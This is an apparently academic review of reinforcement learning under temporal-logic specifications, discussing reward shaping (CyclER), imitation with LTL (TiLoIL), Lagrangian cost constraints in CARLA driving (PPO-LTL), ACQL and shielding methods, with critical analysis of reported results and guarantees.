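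Shah and colleagues work through a short run in FlatWorld. The automaton ticks off red, green and yellow in that order, and allows for the possibility that the agent is in several regions at once. The agent reaches red, moves on through empty space, and reaches green, where the run ends. It never reached yellow, so under eventual discounting alone it would earn nothing. CyclER compares the run with three paths:

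| Accepting path | Credit for red | Credit for green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, green and yellow all at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, then green and yellow together | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The third path is chosen, so the agent receives 1/3 for reaching red and 1/3 for reaching green. Choosing the path after the run matters because the designer may not know which paths are possible. In FlatWorld, for example, green and yellow do not overlap, so no agent can complete the second path.

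That impossible path still affects the rewards. A run that reaches only red matches it best and earns 1/2. Then reaching green raises the total by just 1/6, to 2/3, and reaching yellow adds the last 1/3. The credit always rises with progress, but in uneven steps, for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

A completed round earns exactly 1 in total, the same as an accepting visit without CyclER. Shah and colleagues can therefore prove that, if γ_φ is close enough to 1, the best policy under the new rewards still has nearly the highest satisfaction probability. They assume that a single bound M limits how late any violating run can make its last accepting visit. With M = 100 and a tolerance of 0.05, γ_φ must be at least 0.9995. The wet ramp has no such bound, because a robot may be lucky for any number of rounds.

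Partial credit helps little when the automaton has few intermediate steps. For FG x, which requires x to hold permanently from some point on, CyclER gives the same reward as before. A second version therefore also rewards movement towards the next transition, measured by robustness. If the next goal is the red region, the robustness is minus the distance to it, so every step that shortens the distance earns a little credit.

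Applying robustness to the whole formula works much worse, because the formula describes an endless task but each run is finite. A run that reaches red and green can score lower than one that reaches no region and clips the edge of blue. Completing three rounds scores about the same as completing one.

### Experiments

Besides FlatWorld, Shah and colleagues used two simulated robot environments from Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection. In ZonesEnv, a robot has to keep visiting four coloured zones, and it receives a small negative reward in hazard areas. In ButtonsEnv, it has to press two particular buttons repeatedly without touching moving obstacles, and it receives a small reward in bonus regions. They used the robustness version of CyclER in both environments.

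They trained each method with five random seeds, then averaged 50 runs of the best policies found during training. These runs were longer than the training runs so that the agent had time for repeated visits. Two of the baselines reward the robustness of the whole formula, TLTL over the full run and BHNR over a moving window.

| Method | FlatWorld visits | FlatWorld reward | ZonesEnv visits | ZonesEnv reward | ButtonsEnv visits | ButtonsEnv reward |
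|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 45.3 | 1.8 | −27.8 | 2.6 | 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0 | 103.4 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 0.0 | 118.8 |
| LCER, formula only | 0.8 | 30.8 | 0.0 | −2.7 | 0.6 | 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 35.8 |

CyclER was the only method that made repeated accepting visits in any environment. In FlatWorld, the unshaped baseline earned more than twice as much reward as CyclER by finding clusters of purple regions and staying there. The baseline's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 76.6, so the difference of 58 is a poor estimate of how much reward an agent gives up to satisfy the formula. In ZonesEnv, the methods that ignored the formula lost less than 5 to the hazards, while CyclER lost 27.8.

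Removing the purple reward from the baseline's training helped, which suggests that the reward was part of the distraction, but removing it did not solve the problem. In one FlatWorld run, the agent completed a round and then turned back without heading for red or yellow again.

To see whether the reward has any influence once the agent obeys the formula, Shah and colleagues also trained CyclER on the formula alone. This agent averaged 2.2 visits and a reward of 27.4, compared with 2.0 visits and 45.3 for the agent trained on both the formula and the reward. Training on both raised the average reward by 65%, and pictures of the runs show this agent detouring to purple regions. The loss of 0.2 visits is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. They made this comparison only in FlatWorld.

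### The jump between 200 and 300

Shah and colleagues then varied λ for CyclER in FlatWorld:

| λ | Accepting visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

The agent ignores the formula when λ is below the jump and makes about two rounds when it is above, and none of the four settings gives a result in between. These figures look more like a switch than what the paper describes, a trade-off that becomes milder once λ is large enough for the agent to satisfy the formula.

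The weighted sum cannot fully explain this switch, although it can produce one by itself, as it did with the two routes at λ = 60. The policy learned at λ = 300 makes 2.0 visits and earns a reward of 37.2, so at λ = 100 it would score roughly 237, compared with 62.7 for the policy the agent learned at that weight. Discounting does not reverse the order, because an accepting visit is worth 100 at λ = 100 however late it comes. The agent therefore did not find the best policy for its own objective at either λ = 100 or λ = 200.

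The weight λ also affects whether the agent learns the task at all. Early in training, the reward for completing part of a round competes with the reward from purple regions. At λ = 100, reaching red and green earns 67, about as much as the agent gets from purple regions in a whole run. At λ = 300, it earns 200. This may explain why learning succeeded only at the higher weights, although the experiment did not test this. An agent's failure to satisfy the formula at some λ is therefore not evidence that satisfying it would lose more of the other reward than that λ makes up for.

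The sweep is too coarse to show a trade-off above the jump. At λ = 400, the reward was 45.3 in the main experiment but 34.3 in the sweep. That difference of 11 is almost four times the difference between λ = 300 and λ = 400 in the sweep. The best weight also varied between environments, from 400 in FlatWorld to 200 in ZonesEnv and 100 in ButtonsEnv, and Shah and colleagues' only method for choosing it is to try several values.

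### What a count of visits reveals

None of these results is a satisfaction probability. A run satisfies the FlatWorld formula if it makes infinitely many rounds and never enters blue, and two rounds in a finite run are compatible with almost anything afterwards. Three policies could all average 2.0 visits:

- The first makes two rounds in every test run and would continue safely for ever, so its satisfaction probability is 1.
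- The second makes four rounds in half of its runs and would continue safely, but enters blue at the start of the other half. Its satisfaction probability is 0.5.
- The third makes two rounds in every run and then always enters blue, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

When the test runs are long enough for a competent agent to complete a round, an average of zero visits shows that the agent has not learned the task.

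The count also depends on speed, which does not affect whether the formula is satisfied. An agent that detours to purple regions completes fewer rounds in a fixed time, even if it would continue forever. The drop from 2.2 to 2.0 visits may therefore reflect only slower rounds, with no loss of satisfaction probability. Training has the same bias because a FlatWorld training run lasts 120 steps. A visit that would come at step 130 earns no reward, although eventual discounting was meant to make delay irrelevant.

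In small environments, researchers can calculate the exact probability that a policy satisfies the formula. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) does this for each learned policy with PRISM, a model checker. Voloshin and colleagues call doing this in continuous environments a challenging open problem. A designer can still test a version of the formula with a deadline, such as "complete two rounds within 500 steps without entering blue". If all of 50 independent runs pass, the probability of passing is at least 0.94 with 95% confidence. This number would have been more useful than the average count because it separates runs that break the safety rule from runs that are only slow.

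### Using demonstrations to ease exploration

CyclER still depends on the agent finding the first steps of a task by chance. In *Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fan and Zhu (2025) give the agent recorded demonstrations instead. Their method, TiLoIL, needs only the sequence of states in each demonstration, not the actions. They used five demonstrations per task, and in tasks that repeat forever, each demonstration contained at most two accepting visits.

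Ordinary imitation fails on such short recordings. A common approach trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the agent's, and rewards the agent for states that resemble the demonstrator's. States near the goal receive the highest rewards because they differ most from those an untrained agent visits. The agent can therefore stay near the goal without ever reaching it and starting another round.

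TiLoIL cuts both the demonstrations and the agent's own runs into segments at every accepting visit. The goal in every segment is to reach an accepting state from wherever the agent is, so one recorded round can guide any number of later ones. The algorithm also fixes the value of an accepting state at 1/(1 − γ), high enough that finishing a round is worth more than lingering nearby. A separate discriminator for each stage of the automaton gives rewards along the way, scaled so that any state in a later stage earns more than any state in an earlier one.

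Fan and Zhu compared TiLoIL with LCER, CyclER and several imitation methods on nine tasks, with ten seeds each. In a task where a simulated car had to circle a track, TiLoIL completed three to four laps in 500 steps, while the other methods struggled to finish one. Without the segments, TiLoIL could not solve that task or another in which a simulated two-legged robot had to flip repeatedly. They report that CyclER had difficulty in environments with many dimensions. Like Shah and colleagues, they measured discounted accepting visits rather than satisfaction probability, which they consider intractable to compute.

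These tasks had no separate reward to maximise. Fan and Zhu assume that imitating the demonstrator and satisfying the formula never conflict, so the results give no information about the trade-off that λ controls. Producing the demonstrations also required the kind of work that a formula is supposed to save. The researchers designed a dense reward by hand for each stage of each task and trained a policy on it.

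Other researchers change the source of the learning signal. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses a simulator that lets the algorithm calculate how a small change in an action would alter the outcome. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) avoid exploration by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a fixed set of recorded runs. They add a term to the training objective that penalises predicted behaviour for violating a formula over finite runs. In navigation tasks, the added term improved satisfaction of the formula, and the return remained competitive with that of the same networks trained without the term.

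## Turning rule violations into costs: simulated driving

Shah and colleagues chose the weight λ by trying several values. In a Lagrangian method, the designer instead sets a limit on rule violations, and the algorithm adjusts λ during training to keep the agent within that limit. Zhang and colleagues apply this method to temporal-logic rules in simulated navigation and driving in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, PPO-LTL, extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

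### From a traffic rule to a cost

Several groups have translated traffic law into LTL. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) does so for dual carriageways and tests the formulas on a public dataset. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) covers a Chinese regulation that forbids vehicles to proceed when the light for their lane is red. A simplified version is G(red → ¬cross), where "cross" means the car crosses the stop line at that step.

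*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an early method for turning such a rule into a cost. One function translates each step of the environment into a symbol, an automaton reads the symbol, and a second function assigns a cost to the automaton's new state. For the red-light rule, the automaton needs only two states, "clean" and "violated". It moves to "violated" when it reads red and cross together, and stays there because nothing the car does later can undo the offence.

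The designer still has to decide when to charge. Here are three options for a car that runs two red lights:

| Step | What the car does | Automaton state | Charge once | Charge every step | Charge each offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waits at a red light | clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | crosses on red | violated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | drives on | violated | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | crosses another line on red | violated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
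| 5 | drives on | violated | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A monitor has to return to its "clean" state after each violation so that the next one is also penalised. PPO-LTL tracks its rules with limit-deterministic Büchi automata and converts violations into penalties. Its driving rules cover collisions, leaving the road, crossing lane markings, heading, weaving, speeding and jerky steering.

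Costs of this kind only work for rules that a car can break at a definite moment. No finite drive violates "eventually reach the destination", so a parked car incurs no cost for failing to arrive, and the incentive to move has to come from the reward.

### How the price of a violation rises

Let J_R(θ) be the expected return of a policy with network parameters θ, and J_C(θ) its expected discounted cost. With a budget d, the problem is

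$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d$$

The algorithm combines the two in a Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,(J_C(\theta)-d),$$

and alternates between improving θ for the current λ and updating λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\{\Lambda,\ \max\{0,\ \lambda+\beta(\hat J_C-d)\}\}$$

Here Ĵ_C is the estimated cost, β is a learning rate and Λ is a cap. If the estimated cost is 0.25, the budget is 0.02 and β is 0.01, one update raises λ by 0.0023.

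*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations and warns that the policy breaks its constraints if λ adapts too slowly. PID Lagrangian methods also respond to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how fast that excess is changing, which reduces oscillations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that push the cost off target, and its method includes the classic and PID updates as special cases. None of these methods makes early training safe. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that its own Lagrangian algorithm is safe only once training has converged.

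### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that, on average over training, PPO-LTL gets within some distance of a stationary point. At such a point, no small change to the policy improves the Lagrangian, and the update rule leaves λ unchanged. The distance depends partly on the noise and bias in the estimates.

The theorem does not guarantee that the policy satisfies the formula, or even that it meets the budget. If λ has reached its cap Λ and the cost still exceeds the budget, the update leaves λ unchanged, so the point counts as stationary.

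The guaranteed distance can also be too large to be informative. Let G be an upper bound on the size of the Lagrangian's gradient with respect to θ, and let G_C be the corresponding bound for the cost. Even with perfect estimates and unlimited training, the bound on the average squared gradient contains the term 2√2 ΛG_C G. Since the squared gradient can never exceed G², the bound is informative only if G is more than about 2.8 times ΛG_C. The corresponding bound for λ contains G²/(2β), which is 50G² when β = 0.01. The theorem therefore provides little assurance about a trained policy, so support for PPO-LTL has to come from its experiments.

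### Results in ZonesEnv and CARLA

Zhang and colleagues trained agents for 200,000 steps in ZonesEnv and 100,000 steps in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three random seeds each. Monitoring the formulas added about 4% to training time in ZonesEnv and less than 1% in CARLA. They tested a stricter variant, PPO-LTL-A, and a looser one, PPO-LTL-B.

In ZonesEnv, adding the formulas made the robot hit walls slightly more often. The wall-hit rate was 3.7% with plain PPO, 4.3% with PPO-LTL-A and 4.7% with PPO-LTL-B. PPO with shielding, which blocks actions that would break a rule, had a rate of 12.0%. PPO-Lagrangian, which has a cost budget but no temporal-logic monitor, earned the highest reward, 23.23. Zhang and colleagues call this reward deceptive because the agent ignored the temporal rules and accumulated a violation cost of 56.98.

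Across four cost limits from 0.03 to 0.10, PPO-LTL's reward stayed between 17.9 and 18.6. The strictest limit had the highest wall-hit rate, 6.7%. The final λ never exceeded 0.0072.

The CARLA results cover eight methods. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are two further baselines, and PPO-Mask rules out some actions with hand-written heuristics.

| Method | Route completion | Collision rate | Collisions | Episode length | Distance | Speed | Cost | Final λ | Deviation from lane centre |
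|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 8.0 | 4,030 | 6.58 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.77 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.083 ± 0.111 | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 7.3 | 9,460 | 6.37 | 0.07 | – | – | 0.87 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.027 ± 0.011 | 0.336 ± 0.063 | 57.3 | 926 | 6.92 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.12 |
| PPO-Mask | 0.010 ± 0.012 | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 38.0 | 1,338 | 2.38 | 1.06 | – | – | 0.37 |
| PPO-Shielding | 0.072 ± 0.036 | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 164.3 | 93 | 18.87 | 10.63 | – | – | 0.52 |
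| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 103.0 | 6,616 | 7.78 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 154.3 | 703 | 5.96 | 3.57 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 10.0 | 4,859 | 12.79 | 1.48 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

The clearest gain is in route completion. PPO-LTL-B covers far more of the route than plain PPO, but still less than a quarter of it. Several baselines hardly drive. TIRL-PPO, for example, survives for thousands of steps by almost standing still.

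### Is the safety gain consistent?

Zhang and colleagues say that PPO-LTL consistently reduces safety violations. The wall-hit rates in ZonesEnv contradict this, at least in comparison with plain PPO. In CARLA, PPO-LTL-A has a 45% lower collision rate than PPO, but the results vary so much between seeds that this could easily be chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds, the difference of 0.119 is only 1.3 times its standard error. *CaRL* (2025) also trains driving agents in CARLA, and it averages five training seeds and evaluates each three times because the results vary so much.

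The paper's 20 further CARLA variants cast further doubt on the gain. Their collision rates average 0.25, close to plain PPO's 0.262, and all are higher than PPO-LTL-A's. Some variants deliberately loosen the rules, so a worse average is unsurprising. But removing the collision rule altogether gave a rate of 0.159, lower than the 0.233 from a set of rules focused on collisions and the 0.229 from tightening the cost limit to 0.001. If the rules prevented collisions, we would expect removing the collision rule to give the highest of these three rates.

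The values of λ raise the same doubt. PPO-LTL-A ended with a cost of 0.25, about 12 times its limit of 0.02, and a λ of only 0.03. With λ that low, the whole cost lowers the objective by less than 0.01. PPO-LTL-B met its limit of 0.1 but ended with a λ that rounds to 0.00. Unless λ was much higher earlier in training, the Lagrangian penalty can hardly have influenced what either agent learned.

It is also unclear to what extent the reported measures reflect violations of the formulas. Only one of the seven driving rules concerns collisions, and that rule, "never collide", needs no memory of the past. The main table has no violation rate for speeding, weaving or crossing lane markings. Its two collision columns also rank the methods differently, with PPO-LTL-A having the lowest collision rate but the second-highest number of collisions. Zhang and colleagues define violation rates as events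 per step, but 8 collisions in episodes of 4,030 steps would give a rate of at most 0.002, far below the 0.262 in the table.

Quint and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what an automaton adds, training PPO-Lagrangian in twelve Safety Gym environments with and without the automaton's state as an extra network input. The reported violations were those the automaton counted. The extra input reduced violations in nine of the twelve environments and raised the return in seven.

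*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) measures safety more directly, by the share of runs with at least one violation. In one task, a humanoid robot had to squat while keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. Their method, which builds the constraint into every policy update instead of adjusting a λ, was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, with very similar performance. Plain PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method, but only with the right penalty, which differed greatly between tasks.

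### From expected cost to violation probability

A cost budget can limit the probability of breaking the rules, under certain conditions. Let C be the total undiscounted cost of a run. Suppose that costs are never negative and that every violating run costs at least 1. Then C is at least 1 when the run violates the formula and at least 0 when it does not, so

$$\Pr(\pi\not\models\varphi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathbf 1[\tau\not\models\varphi]\big]\le\mathbb E_\pi[C]$$

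A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees a satisfaction probability of at least 0.95. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for an agent that must stay in a safe region for a fixed number of steps.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can meet a budget of 1 or more and still violate the rules in every run. Quint and colleagues used a budget of 25 in Safety Gym, so an agent that touched a hazard 20 times per run would stay within it.

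A small budget can make the policy too cautious. If a car that runs one red light typically runs four, and each offence adds 1 to the cost, a budget of 0.05 allows this in only 1.25% of runs, although the designer would have accepted 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the cost is the fraction of steps spent in unsafe states, constraining the cost instead of the violation probability reduces the reward by at most λ*δT/(T + 1). Here δ is the permitted violation probability, T is the last step, and λ* is the Lagrange multiplier of the cost constraint at the optimum.

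Assigning a cost only to the first violation removes this gap, because the expected cost then equals the violation probability. The automaton makes this easy, since its state records whether the car has already broken the rule. After the first violation, however, the agent has no reason to obey the rule for the rest of the run, so the designer may want to end the run there. A single cost is also a sparse signal. When Mestres and colleagues constrained the probability directly, learning tended to stall, so they went back to a cost for each step.

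The bound no longer holds with discounting. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the discounted cost, so a policy that runs a red light at that step in every run stays within a limit of 0.01. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) interprets the expected discounted cost as the probability that the agent breaks the rule before a random stopping time, provided the agent incurs the cost only once. For γ = 0.99, this stopping time comes after about 100 steps on average. Later violations count for little because the stopping time has probably passed by then.

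Mestres and colleagues calculate how much this matters over steps 0 to T. If the agent has a discounted budget of δ/(T + 1) per step, its violation probability is at most

$$\delta\,\kappa(\gamma),\qquad \kappa(\gamma)=\frac1{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{-t}$$

Their humanoid runs last 500 steps, for which κ is about 1.3 when γ = 0.999 but about 30 when γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, a designer who aims for a violation probability of 1% can therefore only be sure of staying below 30%. Dividing the budget by κ restores the guarantee but makes the agent more cautious. For tasks that never end, Paternain and colleagues obtain a guarantee only up to a chosen time. Keeping the violation probability below 1% up to step 500 with γ = 0.99 requires a total discounted cost of at most 0.000066.

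Implementations often use undiscounted costs to update λ. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes the standard PPO-Lagrangian update, which uses the average total cost of complete episodes. This average matches the bound better than the discounted cost used in PPO-LTL's theory.

Weighting the rules causes a different problem. Suppose a collision costs 1 and crossing a lane marking costs 0.1. A run that violates a rule may then cost as little as 0.1, so the bound on the violation probability becomes E[C]/0.1, and a budget of 0.02 guarantees only that this probability is at most 20%. A shared budget also lets the agent trade one rule for another. The car can collide more often if it crosses lane markings less often. Giving each rule its own budget prevents this but adds more multipliers to adjust.

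We therefore can't infer a satisfaction probability from the costs in the CARLA table. If every violation added at least 1 to the cost, a total cost of 0.08 would mean that PPO-LTL-B broke a rule in at most 8% of episodes. Its reported collision rate is 0.170, so either its violations add less than 1 or the two numbers measure different things.

### Constraining the worst moment instead of the total

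*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) gives each stage of a task its own safety condition instead of adding up costs. Its method, ACQL, finds the automaton states from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula and forbids any label that would lead to them. For example, a robot may have to avoid a region until it reaches its first goal, but be free to enter it afterwards.

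The robustness of the current safety condition gives a number c at every step, which is negative if the robot breaks the condition. ACQL requires the expected value of the lowest c in a run to be positive. It learns two functions: Q^r(s, a) estimates future reward, and Q^c(s, a) estimates the lowest future c. In each state the agent takes

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a:\;Q^c(s,a)>0}Q^r(s,a)$$

If no action passes the test, the agent takes the one with the highest Q^c. Unlike in PPO-LTL, a large reward cannot outweigh a predicted violation, because no weight λ trades one off against the other. The designer also doesn't have to choose a cost budget, because zero is a natural limit for every task.

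This condition, like any on expected robustness, does not bound the probability of a violation. A robot whose lowest c is 0.5 in 80% of runs and −0.5 in the rest would meet the condition. A positive value guarantees compliance only when runs have no randomness. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges in finite environments if a discount factor for safety rises to 1 during training. In the experiments, they capped it at 0.98, which gives little weight to violations more than about 100 steps ahead.

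They tested ACQL on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five million training steps and five seeds. The baselines were the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which learns a separate policy for each subgoal and penalises unsafe steps, and CRM-RS, which uses reward machines and ends a run after a violation. These are the success rates on the tasks with a safety rule:

| Robot | Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM-RS |
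|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | reach a goal, avoid a region | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Point mass | avoid a region only until the first goal | 60.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Point mass | repeat two goals, avoid a region | 62.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Quadcopter | reach a goal, avoid a region | 95.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Quadcopter | avoid a region only until the first goal | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Quadcopter | repeat two goals, avoid a region | 82.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
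| Four-legged robot | reach a goal, avoid a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Four-legged robot | avoid a region only until the first goal | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four-legged robot | repeat two goals, avoid a region | 77.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On tasks without a safety rule, LOF did about as well as ACQL in most cases, so the large gap comes mainly from safety. These success rates, unlike a collision rate, measure whether whole runs satisfy the formula, except on the repeating task, where a run succeeds if the robot completes at least one round in 1,000 steps without a violation. The 60% success rate for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8, which matches three of five seeds always succeeding and two always failing. A designer would therefore have to check each trained policy.

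Replacing the minimum with a discounted sum of costs cut the average success rate on safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. This is strong evidence for using the minimum in ACQL, but not against Lagrangian methods, because ACQL uses its cost estimate to rule out individual actions and has no λ to adjust. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on the real arm.

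ACQL needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes formulas such as FG office. In the ACQL experiments, the reward came from the formula, since the agent earned 1 for each step near the final goal. The success rates therefore do not measure how well ACQL would cope with a reward that conflicts with its rules, as the separate driving reward in PPO-LTL can.

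## Blocking actions that would break the formula

Penalising violations discourages them, but an agent may still commit one if the reward is high enough or its estimates are wrong. Shielding instead uses a program, called a shield, to determine from the specification which actions are unacceptable in each situation and block them. The agent then maximises its reward over the remaining actions.

In 2015, Roderick Bloem and others attached shields to finished systems, and Wen, Ehlers and Topcu confined a learner to permitted actions computed in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. Unlike Wen, Ehlers and Topcu's method, a shield needs only a coarse model of whatever matters for safety, so the learner can be a neural network.

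Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield by combining the formula's automaton with this coarse model and treating the result as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever violating the formula, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in the winning region.

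A shield blocks some actions long before any violation would occur. In one example, a water tank has a capacity of 100 litres, and its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

### What a shield removes in a small grid

Suppose a robot has to cross this grid without ever entering the pit, so the formula is G ¬pit:

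| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | free | free | free | free |
| Middle row | free | windy | windy | free |
| Bottom row | start | pit | pit | goal |

Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 20. The run ends at the goal or in the pit. Whatever the robot does in a windy cell, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a gust blows it into the pit.

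The windy cells lie outside the winning region because no action there is certain to avoid the pit, although the cells themselves do not violate the formula. The shield therefore blocks five actions: "right" at the start, "right" in the free cell above it, "left" in the free cell above the goal, and "down" in the two top cells above the wind.

Without a shield, the best route goes through the wind. It takes five steps, has an expected reward of about 14.6, and ends in the pit about 2% of the time. With the shield, the robot goes over the top in seven steps, earns 13 and never falls. The loss of about 1.6 in expected reward comes entirely from blocking "right" in the free cell above the start, because the best unshielded policy would not take the other four blocked actions.

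A weighted objective selects the top route only if λ is above about 82. If the chance of a gust were one in a million, λ would have to exceed about a million. The shield would still block the same five actions, giving up 2 units of reward to avoid a risk of two in a million. The ranked formulation has the same drawback.

Penalties and shielding differ most during learning. An agent that learns from penalties has to break the formula before it can learn to avoid doing so, while a shielded agent complies from its first step, provided the model is correct.

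### Learning behind a shield

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. In the second case, the designer must decide whether the agent receives a punishment for the blocked action or the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still choose forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

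Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielding on a 9 × 9 grid where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order, avoid walls and never stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. An unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations did not reach the same reward as the others.

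The main drawback is that a shield needs a model. If the designer of the small grid leaves out the wind, the shield will allow the risky route. Data alone cannot solve this problem, because no fixed number of samples can rule out a rare gust in an unknown environment. The label "shield" does not guarantee safety either, since the shielding baseline in the CARLA experiments collided about as often as plain PPO.

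### Permitting a small risk

A classical shield must block the windy route, even if the designer would accept a 5% chance of falling. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can enforce such a threshold without restricting some policies that meet it.

Their proof uses an example with a permitted failure probability of 0.5. The agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, it can take a safe action or a dangerous one that always leads to failure. A policy may take the dangerous action in one of the states, but taking it in both makes failure certain. The shield observes only the current run, which doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other state. To keep failure within the limit, the shield must block the dangerous action in at least one state, so it also interferes with an acceptable policy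 that takes the action only there.

One earlier remedy, the δ-shield, blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. This lets small risks add up, as a tolerance applied to each action separately does, and it does not guarantee that the overall risk stays within the threshold. Heck and colleagues instead build shields that keep the overall risk within the threshold and allow more policies as they process more recorded histories. These shields can need a very large number of histories.

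### Why "never" is easier to enforce than "eventually"

A shield can block an action that would break a "never" rule, but an agent can break an "eventually" rule by putting it off for ever, without any single step that the shield could block. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that allows exactly those actions after which some strategy can still guarantee the whole formula. This test alone would let the parcel robot wait for ever, because after each wait it can still deliver at the next step.

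Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, deal with this by adjusting probabilities. Their shield counts how often the agent has passed up an action that makes progress, and raises that action's weight each time by an enforcement parameter. Suppose the parcel robot's own policy delivers with probability 0.01 at each step, and the parameter is 0.1. After n waits the probability of delivery is

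$$\frac{0.01+0.1n}{1+0.1n}$$

This is about 0.5 after 10 waits. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot must deliver after at most 188 waits.

The method requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. Anand and colleagues prove that, if the agent can satisfy the formula from every state, a small enough parameter brings the discounted reward arbitrarily close to that of the unshielded policy. As the parameter shrinks, the parcel robot delivers later and later, so the postponement problem remains, but the designer controls it through the parameter.

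A deadline is a simpler solution. "Reach a charger within 90 steps" can fail at a definite moment, so the agent can treat it as a "never" rule: never let the time left fall below the time needed to reach one.

### Enforcing deadlines throughout training

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use this idea to enforce STL formulas whose targets move. They assume that the robot can move in any direction up to a maximum speed u_max, and that disturbances push it at no more than a known speed w. Each target has a known maximum speed v. The robot can observe where the targets are and how fast they are moving, but does not know where they will go. Every training run starts from a state in which the robot can meet all its deadlines.

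For a single target at distance D with ℓ seconds left, the safety margin is

$$b=\ell-\frac{D+v\ell}{u_{\max}-w}$$

The fraction is the travel time if the target flees at full speed and the disturbance always slows the robot as much as possible. Suppose u_max is 1.2 metres per second, w is 0.2, v is 0.5, and a charger is 20 metres away. The travel time is then 40 seconds, so with 60 seconds left, the margin is 20 seconds. With 40 seconds left at the same distance, the margin is zero, and the robot must head straight for the charger. When there are several tasks, the method first finds an order in which the robot can complete them on time, and then uses the smallest margin.

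At every step, the learning algorithm proposes a velocity u_RL, and a small optimisation problem finds the least correction u that protects the margin:

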